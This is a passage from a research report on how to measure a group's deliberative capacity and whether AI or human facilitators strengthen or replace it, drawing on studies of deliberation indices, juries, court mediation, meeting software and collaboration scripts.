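Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, object that the DQI scores individuals and adds up the results, but doesn't show whether the group weighed everything relevant. Their alternative, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), measures how consistently a group's shared reasons line up with its members' preferences, and does not use the transcript.

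Each member privately completes a survey before and after the discussion. It contains about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, which members rate by how much they agree, and a short list of policies, which they rank. For every pair of members, the evaluator calculates how similar their ratings of the considerations are, and separately how similar their rankings of the policies are. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The index depends on the gap between the two:

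DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

A group scores 1 if every pair of members agrees about policies exactly as much as about considerations. Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, although the formula produces scores below −1 if the average gap is above 1.

Suppose the father, the shopkeeper and the engineer rank closure, vans before nine and humps as they did in the earlier vote. The father and the shopkeeper rank the three schemes in opposite orders, so their preference correlation is −1. If their ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.4, because both worry about speeding and want the shop to survive, the gap between the two correlations is 1.4. For each of the three pairs, the table shows the correlation for considerations, the correlation for preferences and the gap, in that order, before the discussion and after two possible discussions.

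| Pair | Before | After a compromise | After a clearer disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father and shopkeeper | 0.4, −1.0, gap 1.4 | 0.4, 0.5, gap 0.1 | −0.8, −1.0, gap 0.2 |
| Father and engineer | 0.3, −0.5, gap 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, gap 0.2 | −0.3, −0.5, gap 0.2 |
| Shopkeeper and engineer | 0.8, 0.5, gap 0.3 | 0.8, 1.0, gap 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, gap 0.1 |
| Average gap | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DRI | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

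In the compromise, all three residents move the van scheme to the top of their rankings, which fits the concerns they already shared. In the other discussion, nobody changes their ranking, but the residents discover that they value quite different things, which explains why they want different schemes. Both discussions raise the DRI by the same amount, so a group doesn't score higher merely for agreeing.

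Real groups start from less extreme positions. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a twelve-member citizens' jury in Queensland whose DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49 after it discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. In a study in Uppsala, scores improved substantially in the two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that completed the survey twice without deliberating. This makes it less likely that scores rise simply because people get better at filling in the survey.

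Conformity could also raise DRI. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that if people conform only on policies, the gaps widen and DRI falls. If they also conform on considerations, DRI rises, but in their data the gaps also shrank among pairs who continued to disagree. They concede that everyone might unconsciously adopt an expert's framing of the issue, but think this unlikely where a forum hears competing views. It seems more likely with an AI mediator, since every member may read the same summary. A rise in DRI after a mediated discussion could therefore come from the summary's framing, which is another reason to measure DRI on a new issue without the mediator.

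In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026), Veri, one of the index's creators, shows that a group can score as consistent even if people answered at random. The formula counts a small gap between two correlations as consistency, even when both are near zero. In his simulations, random answers scored about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. He proposes giving less weight to pairs in which both correlations are below 0.2, which lowers those scores to 0.13 and −0.09. In five real cases, the correction hardly changed the conclusions.

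Veri's simulations compare how each statement relates to each policy in two halves of a group, whereas the formula above compares people in pairs. Niemeyer and colleagues associate a random pattern of pairs with a score near 0, so the amount of inflation may differ between the two methods. The correction as printed multiplies a weak pair's gap by a number below 1, which would raise the DRI instead of lowering it, so the reported results must come from a different calculation. The manual for *Package {deliberr}*, a free statistics package, offers both an original and an adjusted formula. Before relying on either, an evaluator can test it on random answers to the planned survey to see what score they produce.

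The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) needs a separate set of survey statements for each topic, drawn from public debate. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes producing them as extremely time-consuming. Niemeyer and colleagues warn that scores are strictly comparable only between groups that answered the same survey.

### Hidden-profile tasks

A hidden-profile task is a problem that a group can solve only if its members share facts that each holds privately. It has a correct answer, unlike a real dispute, so it is simple to score.

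Suppose the father, the shopkeeper and the engineer have to choose between two sites for a pedestrian crossing. Under the instructions, the better site is the one with more advantages. Each resident receives a sheet with some facts that all three have and some that only that resident has.

| Site | Advantages on every sheet | Only on the father's | Only on the shopkeeper's | Only on the engineer's | Total |
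|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the school | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| By the shop | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Before they talk, each resident counts two advantages for the school and three for the shop, so all three favour the wrong site. If they compare first impressions and vote, they will all vote for the shop. They can all count four advantages for the school only after they have shared every private fact.

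*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI facilitator with a larger version of this task. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post, each with ten attributes. Every member saw the same four attributes of each candidate plus two that nobody else saw, and each member's information favored a different candidate. The researchers recorded whether all three members chose correctly, how many private facts about the best candidate members shared, and how often they repeated facts that everyone already had.

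All of these measures are worth recording. A group choosing between two sites can easily guess right, and Córdova and colleagues note that groups can also perform poorly when all the information is available. Counting the facts a group shares shows whether it failed to pool its information or failed to use it.

The hidden-profile task measures whether members ask each other what they know, draw out what quiet members know and resist settling too early. It doesn't measure how they handle conflicts of values, because its instructions settle those in advance. In a real dispute, the father might think one child's safety outweighs any number of advantages for the shop, and the residents would have to argue about that. A group could become very good at hidden profiles and still be bad at such an argument. Members also learn how the task works after one attempt, so a repeat needs a new story and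 a comparison group with the same amount of practice.

### Equality, perspective-taking and later behaviour

Equality of speaking is easy to measure as the share of words that would have to move from one person to another for everyone to speak equally. If three residents speak 500, 300 and 100 words, an equal split would be 300 each, so 200 of the 900 words, or 22%, would have to move. This share doesn't measure influence, since someone can talk for a third of the meeting without anybody listening. It also can't be used to measure the group's ability while software is managing the speaking queue, because the software produces the equality.

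The DRI also gives each person a score, based on the pairs that include them. *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged* (Veri, 2024) used these scores from three Swiss citizens' panels on climate change to compare people who took little part in politics with those who took more. By the end, the less engaged members had scores comparable to the others', which an average for the whole group would not have shown.

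Researchers often measure perspective-taking by asking people about themselves. Li and colleagues, for example, asked participants how well they understood the reasons of someone with the opposite position. This measures how confident people are in their understanding, which may not match how much they understand. Researchers could test understanding directly by asking the father to write down why the shopkeeper opposes closing the road, then asking the shopkeeper whether the account is fair and what is missing. If the father accurately gives two of the shopkeeper's three main reasons, he scores two out of three. Other people who agree with the shopkeeper could judge the answers too, so that the score doesn't depend on one person's generosity.

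Listening is harder to observe. *Measuring Democratic Listening* argues that each existing measure on its own misses what matters most for democracy, and combines several into a scale that gives some components strict priority over others. For a small evaluation, testing whether participants can state an opponent's reasons is probably a fair substitute, since a person who hasn't listened will usually do badly.

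None of these measures shows whether a group can organise itself. To test that, an evaluator can give the residents a new dispute, such as one over parking, and ask them to run their own meeting for an hour. Observers who don't know which groups have used an AI mediator can then note whether anyone shares out speaking turns, invites in a quiet member, deals with a quarrel, checks a doubtful fact and makes clear what the group has decided. A month later, the evaluator can ask whether the agreement has held and whether the residents have met again without prompting. Of all the measures, outcomes like these are the closest to what a town council cares about, but they depend partly on luck and on how hard the dispute was, so groups need disputes of similar difficulty.

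### Language models as judges

Coding transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Li and colleagues had Gemma, an open Google model, score more than 10,000 chat messages on the DQI. They ran it three times and repeated the scoring with Gemini, a stronger Google model. Human raters also scored 108 of the messages, with three raters per message. The correlations below compare scores for individual messages. The last column shows how often the model's score exactly matched the human consensus.

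| Dimension | Gemma with itself | Gemma with Gemini | Gemma with people | Same score as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 87% |
| Level of justification | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 61% |
| Content of justification | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 71% |
| Respect for groups | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Respect for demands | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 78% |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 43% |
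| Constructive politics | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 52% |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 15% |

On every dimension, the model's scores matched its own repeated scores more closely than they matched another model's, and matched another model's more closely than people's. Getting consistent scores from a model therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The model agreed reasonably well with people on the total score and the level of justification, but not on respect for groups. On that dimension, the model and the people gave the same score 73% of the time, but only because most messages get the same score. Where scores varied, the model's scores had almost no relation to people's.

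The human ratings used as the standard were not very reliable themselves. All three raters agreed on whether a message was relevant for 84% of messages, and they were paid online participants, not trained coders. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, two people independently coded the purpose of each message in 22% of the transcripts. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. It is sensible to require that level of agreement between human coders before testing whether a model can match them.

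A model judge that is right on average can still distort a comparison between groups. If it favours polished prose, groups that have learned to write more smoothly from an AI mediator will score higher without reasoning any better. The human check by Li and colleagues covered 36 messages from each experimental condition, which is too few to rule out a modest bias. An evaluator should have people code a sample from every condition, without telling them which condition each message came from, and check whether the model's errors favour one condition.

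Flechtner's experiments show that a group can do well on an automated measure of discussion quality with little improvement in how its reasons and preferences fit together. Groups of five AI agents, running on models from late 2025, discussed twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. They averaged 2.94 on an automated version of the DQI, against 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But their DRI rose by only about 0.03 with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents were courteous and gave reasons, but rarely defended incompatible positions. The groups included no people, so the result doesn't show that people who use AI reason badly.

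Evaluators also need to know who wrote the text they are scoring. If the father accepts a suggested message that would score 13 on the DQI, he gets credit for the software's justification and tact. Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping the AI out of the group discussion, and afterwards asked participants whether they had looked anything up with a search engine or another AI system. When a group meets in person, the evaluator can ask people to put their phones away.

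Self-reports need the same caution. In the trial by Li and colleagues, people who reflected alone in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched an unrelated video, yet their groups' discussions scored no worse. The researchers think writing made participants notice gaps in their knowledge. If so, the lower ratings were a sign of progress that someone relying only on the questionnaire would have mistaken for harm.

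### A minimum set of measures

An evaluation of a group's ability to deliberate needs at least one measure of each skill that a mediator might take over. Researchers can collect most of these measures in one unaided meeting about a new dispute, and add a short hidden-profile task on another day.

| Ability | Minimum measure |
|---|---|
| Pooling facts | Hidden-profile task: private facts shared, and whether the group chose correctly |
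| Giving reasons and answering objections | DQI scores for justification, counterarguments and constructive politics, with human coders checking a sample |
| Connecting reasons to preferences as a group | Change in DRI from before to after the unaided discussion |
| Understanding opponents | Written account of an opponent's reasons, judged by people who hold that view |
| Including everyone | Percentage of words that would have to move for equal speaking, with no software managing turns |
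| Running a discussion and settling a dispute | Observers' checklist for the meeting, and a follow-up a month later |

If money is short, the DRI is the first measure to drop, because it needs a new survey for each topic and yields only one group score per discussion, so a comparison requires many groups. The written account of an opponent's reasons and the observed meeting should stay, because they need no special software and test abilities that members don't use when they deal only with a mediator. A satisfaction survey can show whether people would come back, but it shouldn't be counted as evidence of skill.

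## What human facilitation leaves behind when the facilitator goes

A human facilitator can leave a group with as little practice at deliberating as an AI mediator can, so the fair benchmark for an AI mediator is how well people can deliberate on their own after a good human facilitator leaves. Researchers have seldom measured this directly. They have more often asked whether people who attended a facilitated forum later vote, follow politics and think their own views count.

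### A year after a deliberative weekend

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Moderators ran small groups averaging 13 people, and between sessions the participants questioned panels of experts. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 844 people who answered the same surveys but did not attend.

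Over the weekend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. Ten months later, participants had largely drifted back to their old positions, and the remaining difference from the control group seemed to disappear. Other changes lasted. Participants followed the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to say that they had political opinions "worth listening to". They were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They had not been better at this at the end of the weekend, so they probably learned it afterwards, which suggests a continuing interest in politics. A year after the event, 91% of participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group.

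The most striking result is harder to credit to the weekend. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. A difference that large would require about 12 in every 100 people to switch from Trump to Biden. Fishkin and colleagues examined one way the weekend could have caused this, by moving participants to the left on policy, but estimated that this raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 points among people near the political centre, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

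One possible explanation is self-selection, since people who agree to give up a weekend to talk about politics may differ from people who only fill in surveys. Fishkin and colleagues found that the differences in background between the two groups stayed stable from survey to survey, so uneven dropout can't explain the result, though a difference that existed from the start still could. Before the event, the groups gave almost identical answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, and they did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. These checks are reassuring, but they don't rule out that the people who went to Dallas were already more ready to become interested in politics.

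Researchers in Europe have used random selection to reduce this problem. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* describes a field experiment that compared 435 Germans who joined assemblies with their members of parliament to 2,748 randomly selected people from the same districts. Participants gained political trust and political efficacy (the sense that they can understand and influence politics), and their political participation increased. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* reports that two full days in Lisbon's assembly increased people's knowledge of the issue and their belief that government responds to citizens. Random invitations don't remove self-selection if people can decline them, so the cleanest comparison is between everyone the lottery picked, whether or not they attended, and everyone it didn't pick.

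*Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (Van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviews 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 on the lasting effects of minipublics, which are discussion forums of ordinary citizens who roughly represent the population. Some of the studies looked at effects on people who had not taken part. A few findings were consistent, but the evidence for most lasting effects was tentative or mixed.

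Like Adman's study of Swedish workplaces, most of this research measures political attitudes and activity rather than deliberative capacity. Theuwis, Jacobs and van Ham come closer in *A meta-analysis of the effects of democratic innovations on citizens*, which pooled 100 quantitative studies and found that minipublics improved participants' reasoning skills, knowledge and confidence. This is encouraging, but a pooled average doesn't show whether people still reasoned better months later in a group with no moderator. Forums also give participants much more than a facilitator. In Dallas they had balanced briefing papers, experts to question and a weekend away from their usual company, and any of these could have produced the lasting effects.

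### Juries, which run themselves

Jury service offers a way around self-selection, because courts summon jurors, and events outside the jurors' control, such as a guilty plea during the trial or a settlement, often decide whether they deliberate. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) used this as a natural experiment in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*. They collected court records for 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched 65% of them to voting records, which typically covered about five years before and after the trial. They compared jurors who had deliberated with those whose trials had ended early.

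The table shows the estimated difference in later turnout, in percentage points, between each kind of juror and jurors whose trials ended early. The estimates adjust for how often people had voted before. Alternates sat through the trial as reserves but did not join the deliberation.

| Jurors | Reached a verdict | Hung jury | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent voters, criminal trial | +4.3 | +6.8 | +2.2 |
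| Infrequent voters, civil trial | +2.0 | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| Frequent voters, criminal trial | −0.7 | +3.6 | +3.0 |
| Frequent voters, civil trial | 0.0 | −1.3 | −4.2 |

Only the first two figures in the top row are statistically significant, and the 4.3 is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. The −11.1 is large, but its standard error is 17 points. Gastil and colleagues had predicted that the effect would be strongest for infrequent voters on criminal juries, which makes the pattern more believable than if they had searched for it afterwards. The pattern also fits their smaller pilot study, *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (2002), which found an increase of 7.7 points in one county in Washington state. A later analysis by Hans, Gastil and Feller, *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, starts from the same finding that civil juries had shown no overall boost.

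The hung jury result matters to anyone who judges an AI mediator by whether groups agree. Jurors who failed to agree were at least as likely as those who reached a verdict to vote more often afterwards. They had also deliberated longer, for an average of 9 hours compared with 3.6. Among infrequent voters on criminal juries, turnout also rose by about 1.3 points for each charge the jury had to consider. Perhaps working through a difficult decision has a lasting effect on people whether or not they settle it, although a complicated trial could also be more memorable for other reasons.

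Juries are a different benchmark from deliberative polls because jurors run their own discussion, with no outsider in the room. A judge gives instructions and can answer questions. In interviews with Gastil and colleagues, one juror described a foreman who acted as the facilitator, outlining the key points, polling everyone to find out who was uncomfortable, giving those people a chance to talk, and deciding who would speak next when jurors raised their hands. If jury service improves people's ability to deliberate, it does so by making them practise the whole job, including the part that a facilitator or an AI mediator would take over. The voting records can't show whether jury service improves that ability.

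### Groups with and without a facilitator

To find out what a facilitator contributes, researchers need to compare groups with and without one. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?*, did this in Finland with groups of people who already agreed with each other. Such groups are prone to polarisation because members hear one supporting argument after another. Opinions became more extreme in the groups that talked freely, but not in those that had a facilitator and rules for discussion.

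This is good evidence that facilitation improves a discussion while it is going on. But the groups received the facilitator and the rules together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. This matters because a group could keep a list of rules after the facilitator had left. The researchers also didn't bring the facilitated groups back for a second discussion on their own, so in the terms used for tools, they measured aided performance.

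The missing experiment is a second discussion by the same groups without the facilitator. It would show whether the facilitator had taught them something, had only protected them while present, or had left them dependent.

### Solving the problem or teaching the group

Which of these happens may depend on what the facilitator is trying to do. Roger Schwarz, an organisational psychologist, drew the distinction in *The Skilled Facilitator*, a handbook first published in 1994. In what he calls basic facilitation, a group relies on the facilitator's skills to solve a particular problem. The facilitator watches how the group is working and steps in when something goes wrong. The group's process improves while the facilitator is there, but the group will probably need help again with its next hard problem.

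In developmental facilitation, the group wants to solve its problem and permanently improve its process, so the facilitator teaches members to notice what is going wrong and correct it themselves. Suppose the father interrupts the shopkeeper for the third time. A basic facilitator might say, "Let's hear the rest of that point." A developmental facilitator might ask the group what it has noticed about the last few minutes, wait for someone to mention the interruptions, and ask what the residents want to do about them. At the next meeting, the facilitator would leave it to a resident to point out any interruptions.

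The second approach takes longer and can be uncomfortable, since people have to discuss their own behaviour as well as the road. Schwarz recommends it for groups that will go on working together and have a reason to spend the time. Basic facilitation makes more sense for twelve strangers who will meet once to advise on a budget. It would be unfair to criticise an AI mediator for failing to teach such a group, since a good human facilitator wouldn't try to either.

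Schwarz based his distinction on professional experience and did not test it by comparing groups over time. It suggests that asking people to do the work should have a more lasting effect than doing it for them. Researchers in Maryland's courts have collected some of the most detailed evidence on this.

### What mediators do and what happens afterwards

Some Maryland courts offer mediation on the day of trial, often in disputes between landlords and tenants or over small debts. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), from the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, covered 116 of these cases, involving 269 people. Trained observers sat in on the sessions and recorded what the mediators and participants did. A typical session lasted just under an hour, and about half the cases ended in an agreement. Researchers surveyed participants before and after the session,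 phoned them about four months later, and checked the court records after twelve months.

The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which behaviours tend to occur together, to sort the mediators' behaviour into three groups. Eliciting meant asking participants for solutions, summarising their ideas and asking how those ideas would work for them. Reflecting meant restating participants' feelings and underlying interests to them. Offering meant giving opinions, proposing solutions and, in the later analysis, assessing the legal position. The same mediator could do all three in one session. The observers also timed how long the mediator spent in caucus (meeting privately with one side).

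A companion study, summarised in the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, covered 270 people in 135 child custody cases. The researchers found a fourth group of mediator behaviours, directing, which included enforcing rules of conduct, explaining one parent to the other and advocating one parent's ideas. The table gives the later results of both studies. The custody results for reflecting come from six months after mediation, and those for directing come from twelve months after.

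| What the mediator did more of | Later results in small civil cases | Later results in custody cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting solutions | More people said they had changed their approach to conflict; fewer cases returned to court | None listed |
| Reflecting feelings and interests | No significant effect | Parents became more able to work together and gave more weight to the children's needs and the other parent's view |
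| Offering opinions and solutions | People were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say they had changed their approach to conflict | No significant effect |
| Directing | Not a separate group | Parents were more likely to file hostile motions in court, and filed more of them |
| Time in caucus | People felt less able to talk and make a difference; more cases returned to court | None listed |

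"Returned to court" means that someone asked the court to enforce the outcome within twelve months. The researchers estimated the chance of this with a logistic regression, in which each additional unit of a factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The coefficient for eliciting was −1.05, so each additional unit on the eliciting scale multiplied the odds of returning by e^(−1.05), or about 0.35. The coefficient for caucus was 5.80, where one unit is the difference between a session with no caucus and one spent entirely in caucus. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of time in caucus therefore multiplied the odds by e^(0.58), or about 1.8.

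If a case starts with a 35% chance of returning to court (odds of 0.54), one more unit of eliciting lowers that chance to 16% (odds of 0.19), while ten more percentage points of caucus would raise it to 49% (odds of 0.96). These effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise. The reported test statistics imply that the true odds multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.87 for eliciting and from 1.1 to 2.8 for ten points of caucus.

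The estimated effects may also be too large. The regression used 97 cases and 21 explanatory factors. If roughly a third of the cases returned, as happened among the people reached by telephone, there were only about 34 returns, and regressions with so few events per factor tend to exaggerate effects. Mediators spent an average of only 8% of the time in caucus, but some spent as much as 71%, so a few unusual sessions could account for the result on caucusing. The telephone survey's weakness is that it reached only 114 of the 269 participants, and those 114 were more likely than the rest to have felt that the mediator listened to them.

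### Why these are associations

The Maryland mediators chose whether to elicit solutions or hold a caucus as they watched the parties, rather than being randomly assigned to do so. A tenant and landlord who both want to settle will have ideas to offer, so the mediator asks for them. Two people who can't stop shouting are more likely to end up in separate rooms, and also more likely to be back in court the next year. On this explanation, a bad dispute leads to both the caucus and the return to court, and the caucus itself does no harm.

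The researchers anticipated this and adjusted for whether anyone had called the police, how participants felt about mediation beforehand, and how they behaved during the session. These adjustments are sensible, and the results held after them, but a mediator can sense hostility that no survey question measures. Adjusting for behaviour during the session is also a problem, because mediators work partly by changing how people behave. Only an experiment that assigned mediators' methods at random could settle the question. It would also help if a different team repeated the work, because Lorig Charkoudian, who led both studies, was also the head of Community Mediation Maryland, an organisation in the field she was evaluating.

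Some of the results are hard to explain by the choice of method alone. In the custody cases, parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. Yet over the course of mediation they became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe that they could work with the other parent. If hostile parents disliked everything about mediation, they would have rated the mediator poorly too. A private meeting may be pleasant but teach people nothing about dealing with each other. It isn't always pleasant, though. In the small civil cases, people who spent longer in caucus were more likely to complain that the mediator had controlled the outcome and pressured them.

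Reflecting also makes agreements a poor measure of a mediator's work. In the custody cases, parents whose mediators did more of it were less likely to reach an agreement at the time, but were more able to work together six months later. A court that rewarded mediators for settlements would discourage the only method in that study that had good results at that point. In the small civil cases, reflecting made people feel more capable immediately afterwards, but the effect had gone by the follow-up. Parents have to keep dealing with each other, so they have many chances to use whatever they learned, whereas a tenant who has moved out may never speak to the landlord again.

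In this respect the residents are more like the parents, because they will go on living in the same street. But a civic group differs from the parties in both kinds of dispute. A mediator who asks two parties for solutions is asking both of them, but in a group of twelve, three confident people can answer for the rest. The residents can also form alliances, and no judge will hear the case if they fail to agree. Whether people return to court is also a poor measure of their skill at handling disagreement, since it often depends on whether somebody paid what they owed. The finding most relevant to deliberative capacity, that people changed their approach to conflict, is self-reported.

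The Maryland findings on caucus time may not apply to the Habermas Machine, which keeps its members apart from start to finish. The Maryland observers saw no mediation like that, so entering 100% caucus time into their regression would give an alarming figure with no evidence behind it. The Maryland caucuses also interrupted a meeting between people in open dispute, while members of an online group may have no quarrel and may never have met. The studies give a reason to test whether keeping people apart during mediation weakens their ability to work together, but they don't show that it does.

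### Meeting software that needed an expert

Groups have relied on software to run their meetings before. From the 1980s, companies, universities and armed forces installed group support systems, which were networked computers with programs for gathering ideas, sorting them and voting, usually set up in a special meeting room. Everyone could type at once instead of waiting for a turn, and comments were often anonymous, so a junior employee could criticise the director's plan.

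Most of these rooms also had a facilitator, which made it hard to tell whether the software or the person was responsible for a good meeting. In *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*, Anson, Bostrom and Wynne (1995) separated the two by comparing groups that had the software, a human facilitator, both or neither. Groups with a facilitator had better group processes and became more cohesive. A company that bought the software but did without a facilitator therefore risked losing much of the benefit.

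In *Facilitation, GSS, and Training as Sources of Process Restrictiveness and Decision Guidance*, Wheeler and Valacich (1996) tested three ways to get groups to follow a structured decision-making method: a facilitator, software that guided the group through the steps, and training beforehand. Such supports could make groups follow the method more faithfully, and groups that did so could reach better decisions. Of the three, only training stays with members after the session.

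Despite good results in many trials, group support systems spread slowly, and organisations often stopped using them. *Collaboration Engineering with ThinkLets to Pursue Sustained Success with Group Support Systems* (Briggs, de Vreede and Nunamaker, 2003) attributes this to the effort of understanding what the software was for. A user can learn which button starts a vote in a minute, but needs much longer to learn when a vote will help a group and when it will cut off an argument the group needs to have. Organisations therefore hired experts to run the systems for everyone else.

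This worked until the expert facilitator left. Briggs and colleagues argue that economic and political pressures made it hard to keep expert facilitators, especially where they ran one-off meetings for many different departments. A facilitator's salary is easy to see in a budget, while the benefits of better meetings are spread across the organisation. After the facilitator left, the remaining staff didn't know how to use the equipment well, and they hadn't learned to run a good meeting despite attending many.

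Their remedy was to package some of the expert's skill in small pieces called thinkLets. Each thinkLet specifies a tool, how to set it up, and what the person leading the meeting should say and do to produce a particular pattern of group work, such as generating many ideas or narrowing them down. An expert designs a sequence of thinkLets for a task that an organisation performs repeatedly, and the staff who do the task learn to run the sequence themselves.

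One such routine helps a group that disagrees without knowing why. Suppose the residents have five proposals for parking. Each resident privately scores every proposal from 1 to 10, and the software shows how widely the scores are spread. The person leading the meeting picks the proposal with the widest spread and asks why someone might give it a high score, and then why someone might give it a low one. Nobody has to reveal their own score, and the group spends its time on what it actually disagrees about. An ordinary resident can lead the exercise after a little practice, and slips of paper would work in place of the software.

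ThinkLets let a group work without the expert, but the group may still depend on the packaged routines. Someone who has learned a fixed sequence for reviewing risks every quarter may not know what to do when an unfamiliar quarrel breaks out. That matters less for the repeated tasks the approach was designed for. A civic group faces a new problem each time, so its members would need to learn when to use a routine as well as how.

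The history also suggests why dependence on AI could be harder to spot. Organisations discovered how much they relied on facilitators when the facilitators, who were expensive, left. An AI mediator costs little and can attend every meeting, so a group might go for years without finding out what it could do alone.

### Practising with a script

Education researchers have studied packaged routines more rigorously than anyone else, and some have tested what learners can do once the routine is removed. One such routine is the collaboration script, which sets out each learner's tasks and their order during group work. One student might make a claim and support it with evidence, a second might write a counterargument, and both might look for a position that takes account of each. Software can prompt each step, for example by putting the heading "counterargument" in an empty message box.

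Radkowitsch, Vogel and Fischer (2020), in *Good for Learning, Bad for Motivation?*, combined 53 experiments with 5,616 learners that compared scripted with unguided collaboration on computers. Scripts improved knowledge of the subject by 0.24 standard deviations and collaboration skills by 0.72. If scores follow a bell curve, the average scripted learner has better collaboration skills than about 76% of unguided learners. An earlier meta-analysis by Vogel, Wecker and colleagues (2017), *Socio-Cognitive Scaffolding with Computer-Supported Collaboration Scripts*, also found a smaller gain in knowledge (0.20) than in skills (0.95).

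Scripts also did no measurable harm to motivation, which had been a common worry. These results seriously challenge the idea that structure always replaces practice. Learners using a script don't have to remember what comes next, but they still have to do the reasoning, such as thinking of a counterargument when the script calls for one. However, most of the experiments took place in schools and universities, where learners expect instruction, and a test of how to construct an argument is easier than arguing with an angry neighbour.

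Rummel and Spada (2005), in *Learning to Collaborate*, came close to a withdrawal test. They paired medical students with psychology students, who had to combine their knowledge over a video link to diagnose and treat a patient. In a first session, some pairs followed a script, some watched a recorded example of good collaboration, and some worked together without guidance. A fourth set skipped that session. All the pairs then worked on a new case without help.

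This design can detect dependence by comparing the pairs who followed the script or watched the example with those who skipped the first session, and forgone learning by comparing them with those who practised freely. Neither comparison showed harm, and the pairs who had the script or the example generally collaborated better in the second session than the others. The example seemed to help most. In a follow-up, *Learning to Collaborate While Being Scripted or by Observing a Model* (2009), Rummel, Spada and Hauser again got their best results from the example, especially when learners had to reflect on what made it good.

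People can apparently follow a script without working out why it helps, but they are more likely to grasp the principle if they have to explain a good example. Schwarz's developmental facilitator relies on this effect by asking the residents what they have noticed instead of just stopping the interruptions.

The evidence for fading, which means reducing support step by step as learners become able to work without it, is weaker than its popularity as a remedy for dependence on a script suggests. In *From Guided to Self-Regulated Performance of Domain-General Skills*, Wecker and Fischer (2011) gave learners a script for responding to other people's arguments in an online discussion and gradually removed its prompts for some of them. Fading alone did not reliably help learners keep using the strategy. It worked better when a fellow learner also checked whether they were still following the steps.

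A likely reason is that without the prompt to remind them, people slip back into their old habits and practise those for the rest of the session instead of the good one. A partner who is watching still notices when a step is missing, and also gets practice at recognising it. A facilitator who wanted to withdraw from the residents' meetings could copy this. In the third meeting, the facilitator might stop inviting quiet people to speak and ask the courier to watch for them instead. In the fourth, the engineer could take over, so that the group doesn't come to depend on one neighbour as it had on the facilitator.

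## What AI mediators change while they are in use

Nearly all experiments on AI mediators study groups while the mediator is running, so they measure how well groups perform with help. A group with a mediator may do better because its members do more or better work, or because the software does some of the work for them. When the father, the shopkeeper and the engineer choose a site for their pedestrian crossing, an AI mediator could ask the engineer, who has barely spoken, for any facts about the school site. Or it could post a running tally of four advantages for the school and three for the shop. Either message might lead the residents to the right site, but if the mediator posts the tally, it does the counting and comparing for them.

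The division of labour is obvious with the Habermas Machine, where software writes a statement and members endorse it, but it is harder to see in a live discussion. Enríquez and colleagues reviewed experiments and real deployments. They describe the AI as scaffolding, with participants supplying the ideas, exchanging the arguments and reaching the conclusions themselves, but this description fits some of the results better than others.

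### A mediator that picks its moment

The strongest evidence that an AI mediator can improve a group's decision comes from the hidden-profile experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which groups of three chose a candidate for a university post. Each candidate had ratings of average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four and the other two had three each, but three of A's four appeared only on individual members' sheets. Members discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes and earned a bonus if all three of them voted for A.

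The researchers randomly divided 138 groups equally among three conditions. Groups had either no AI, a private AI mediator for each member whose messages nobody else saw, or one shared mediator that wrote to the whole group. The system checked the chat every ten seconds, and when it found a new message, a language model (GPT-5) scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.

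| Intervention | What raised its score | What lowered its score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the ratings mentioned so far | Several topics under discussion at once, or people repeating points | A discussion focused on one clear issue |
| Nudge to a quiet member | Someone silent for the last 8 to 10 messages, or offering only general remarks | Everyone contributing something specific |
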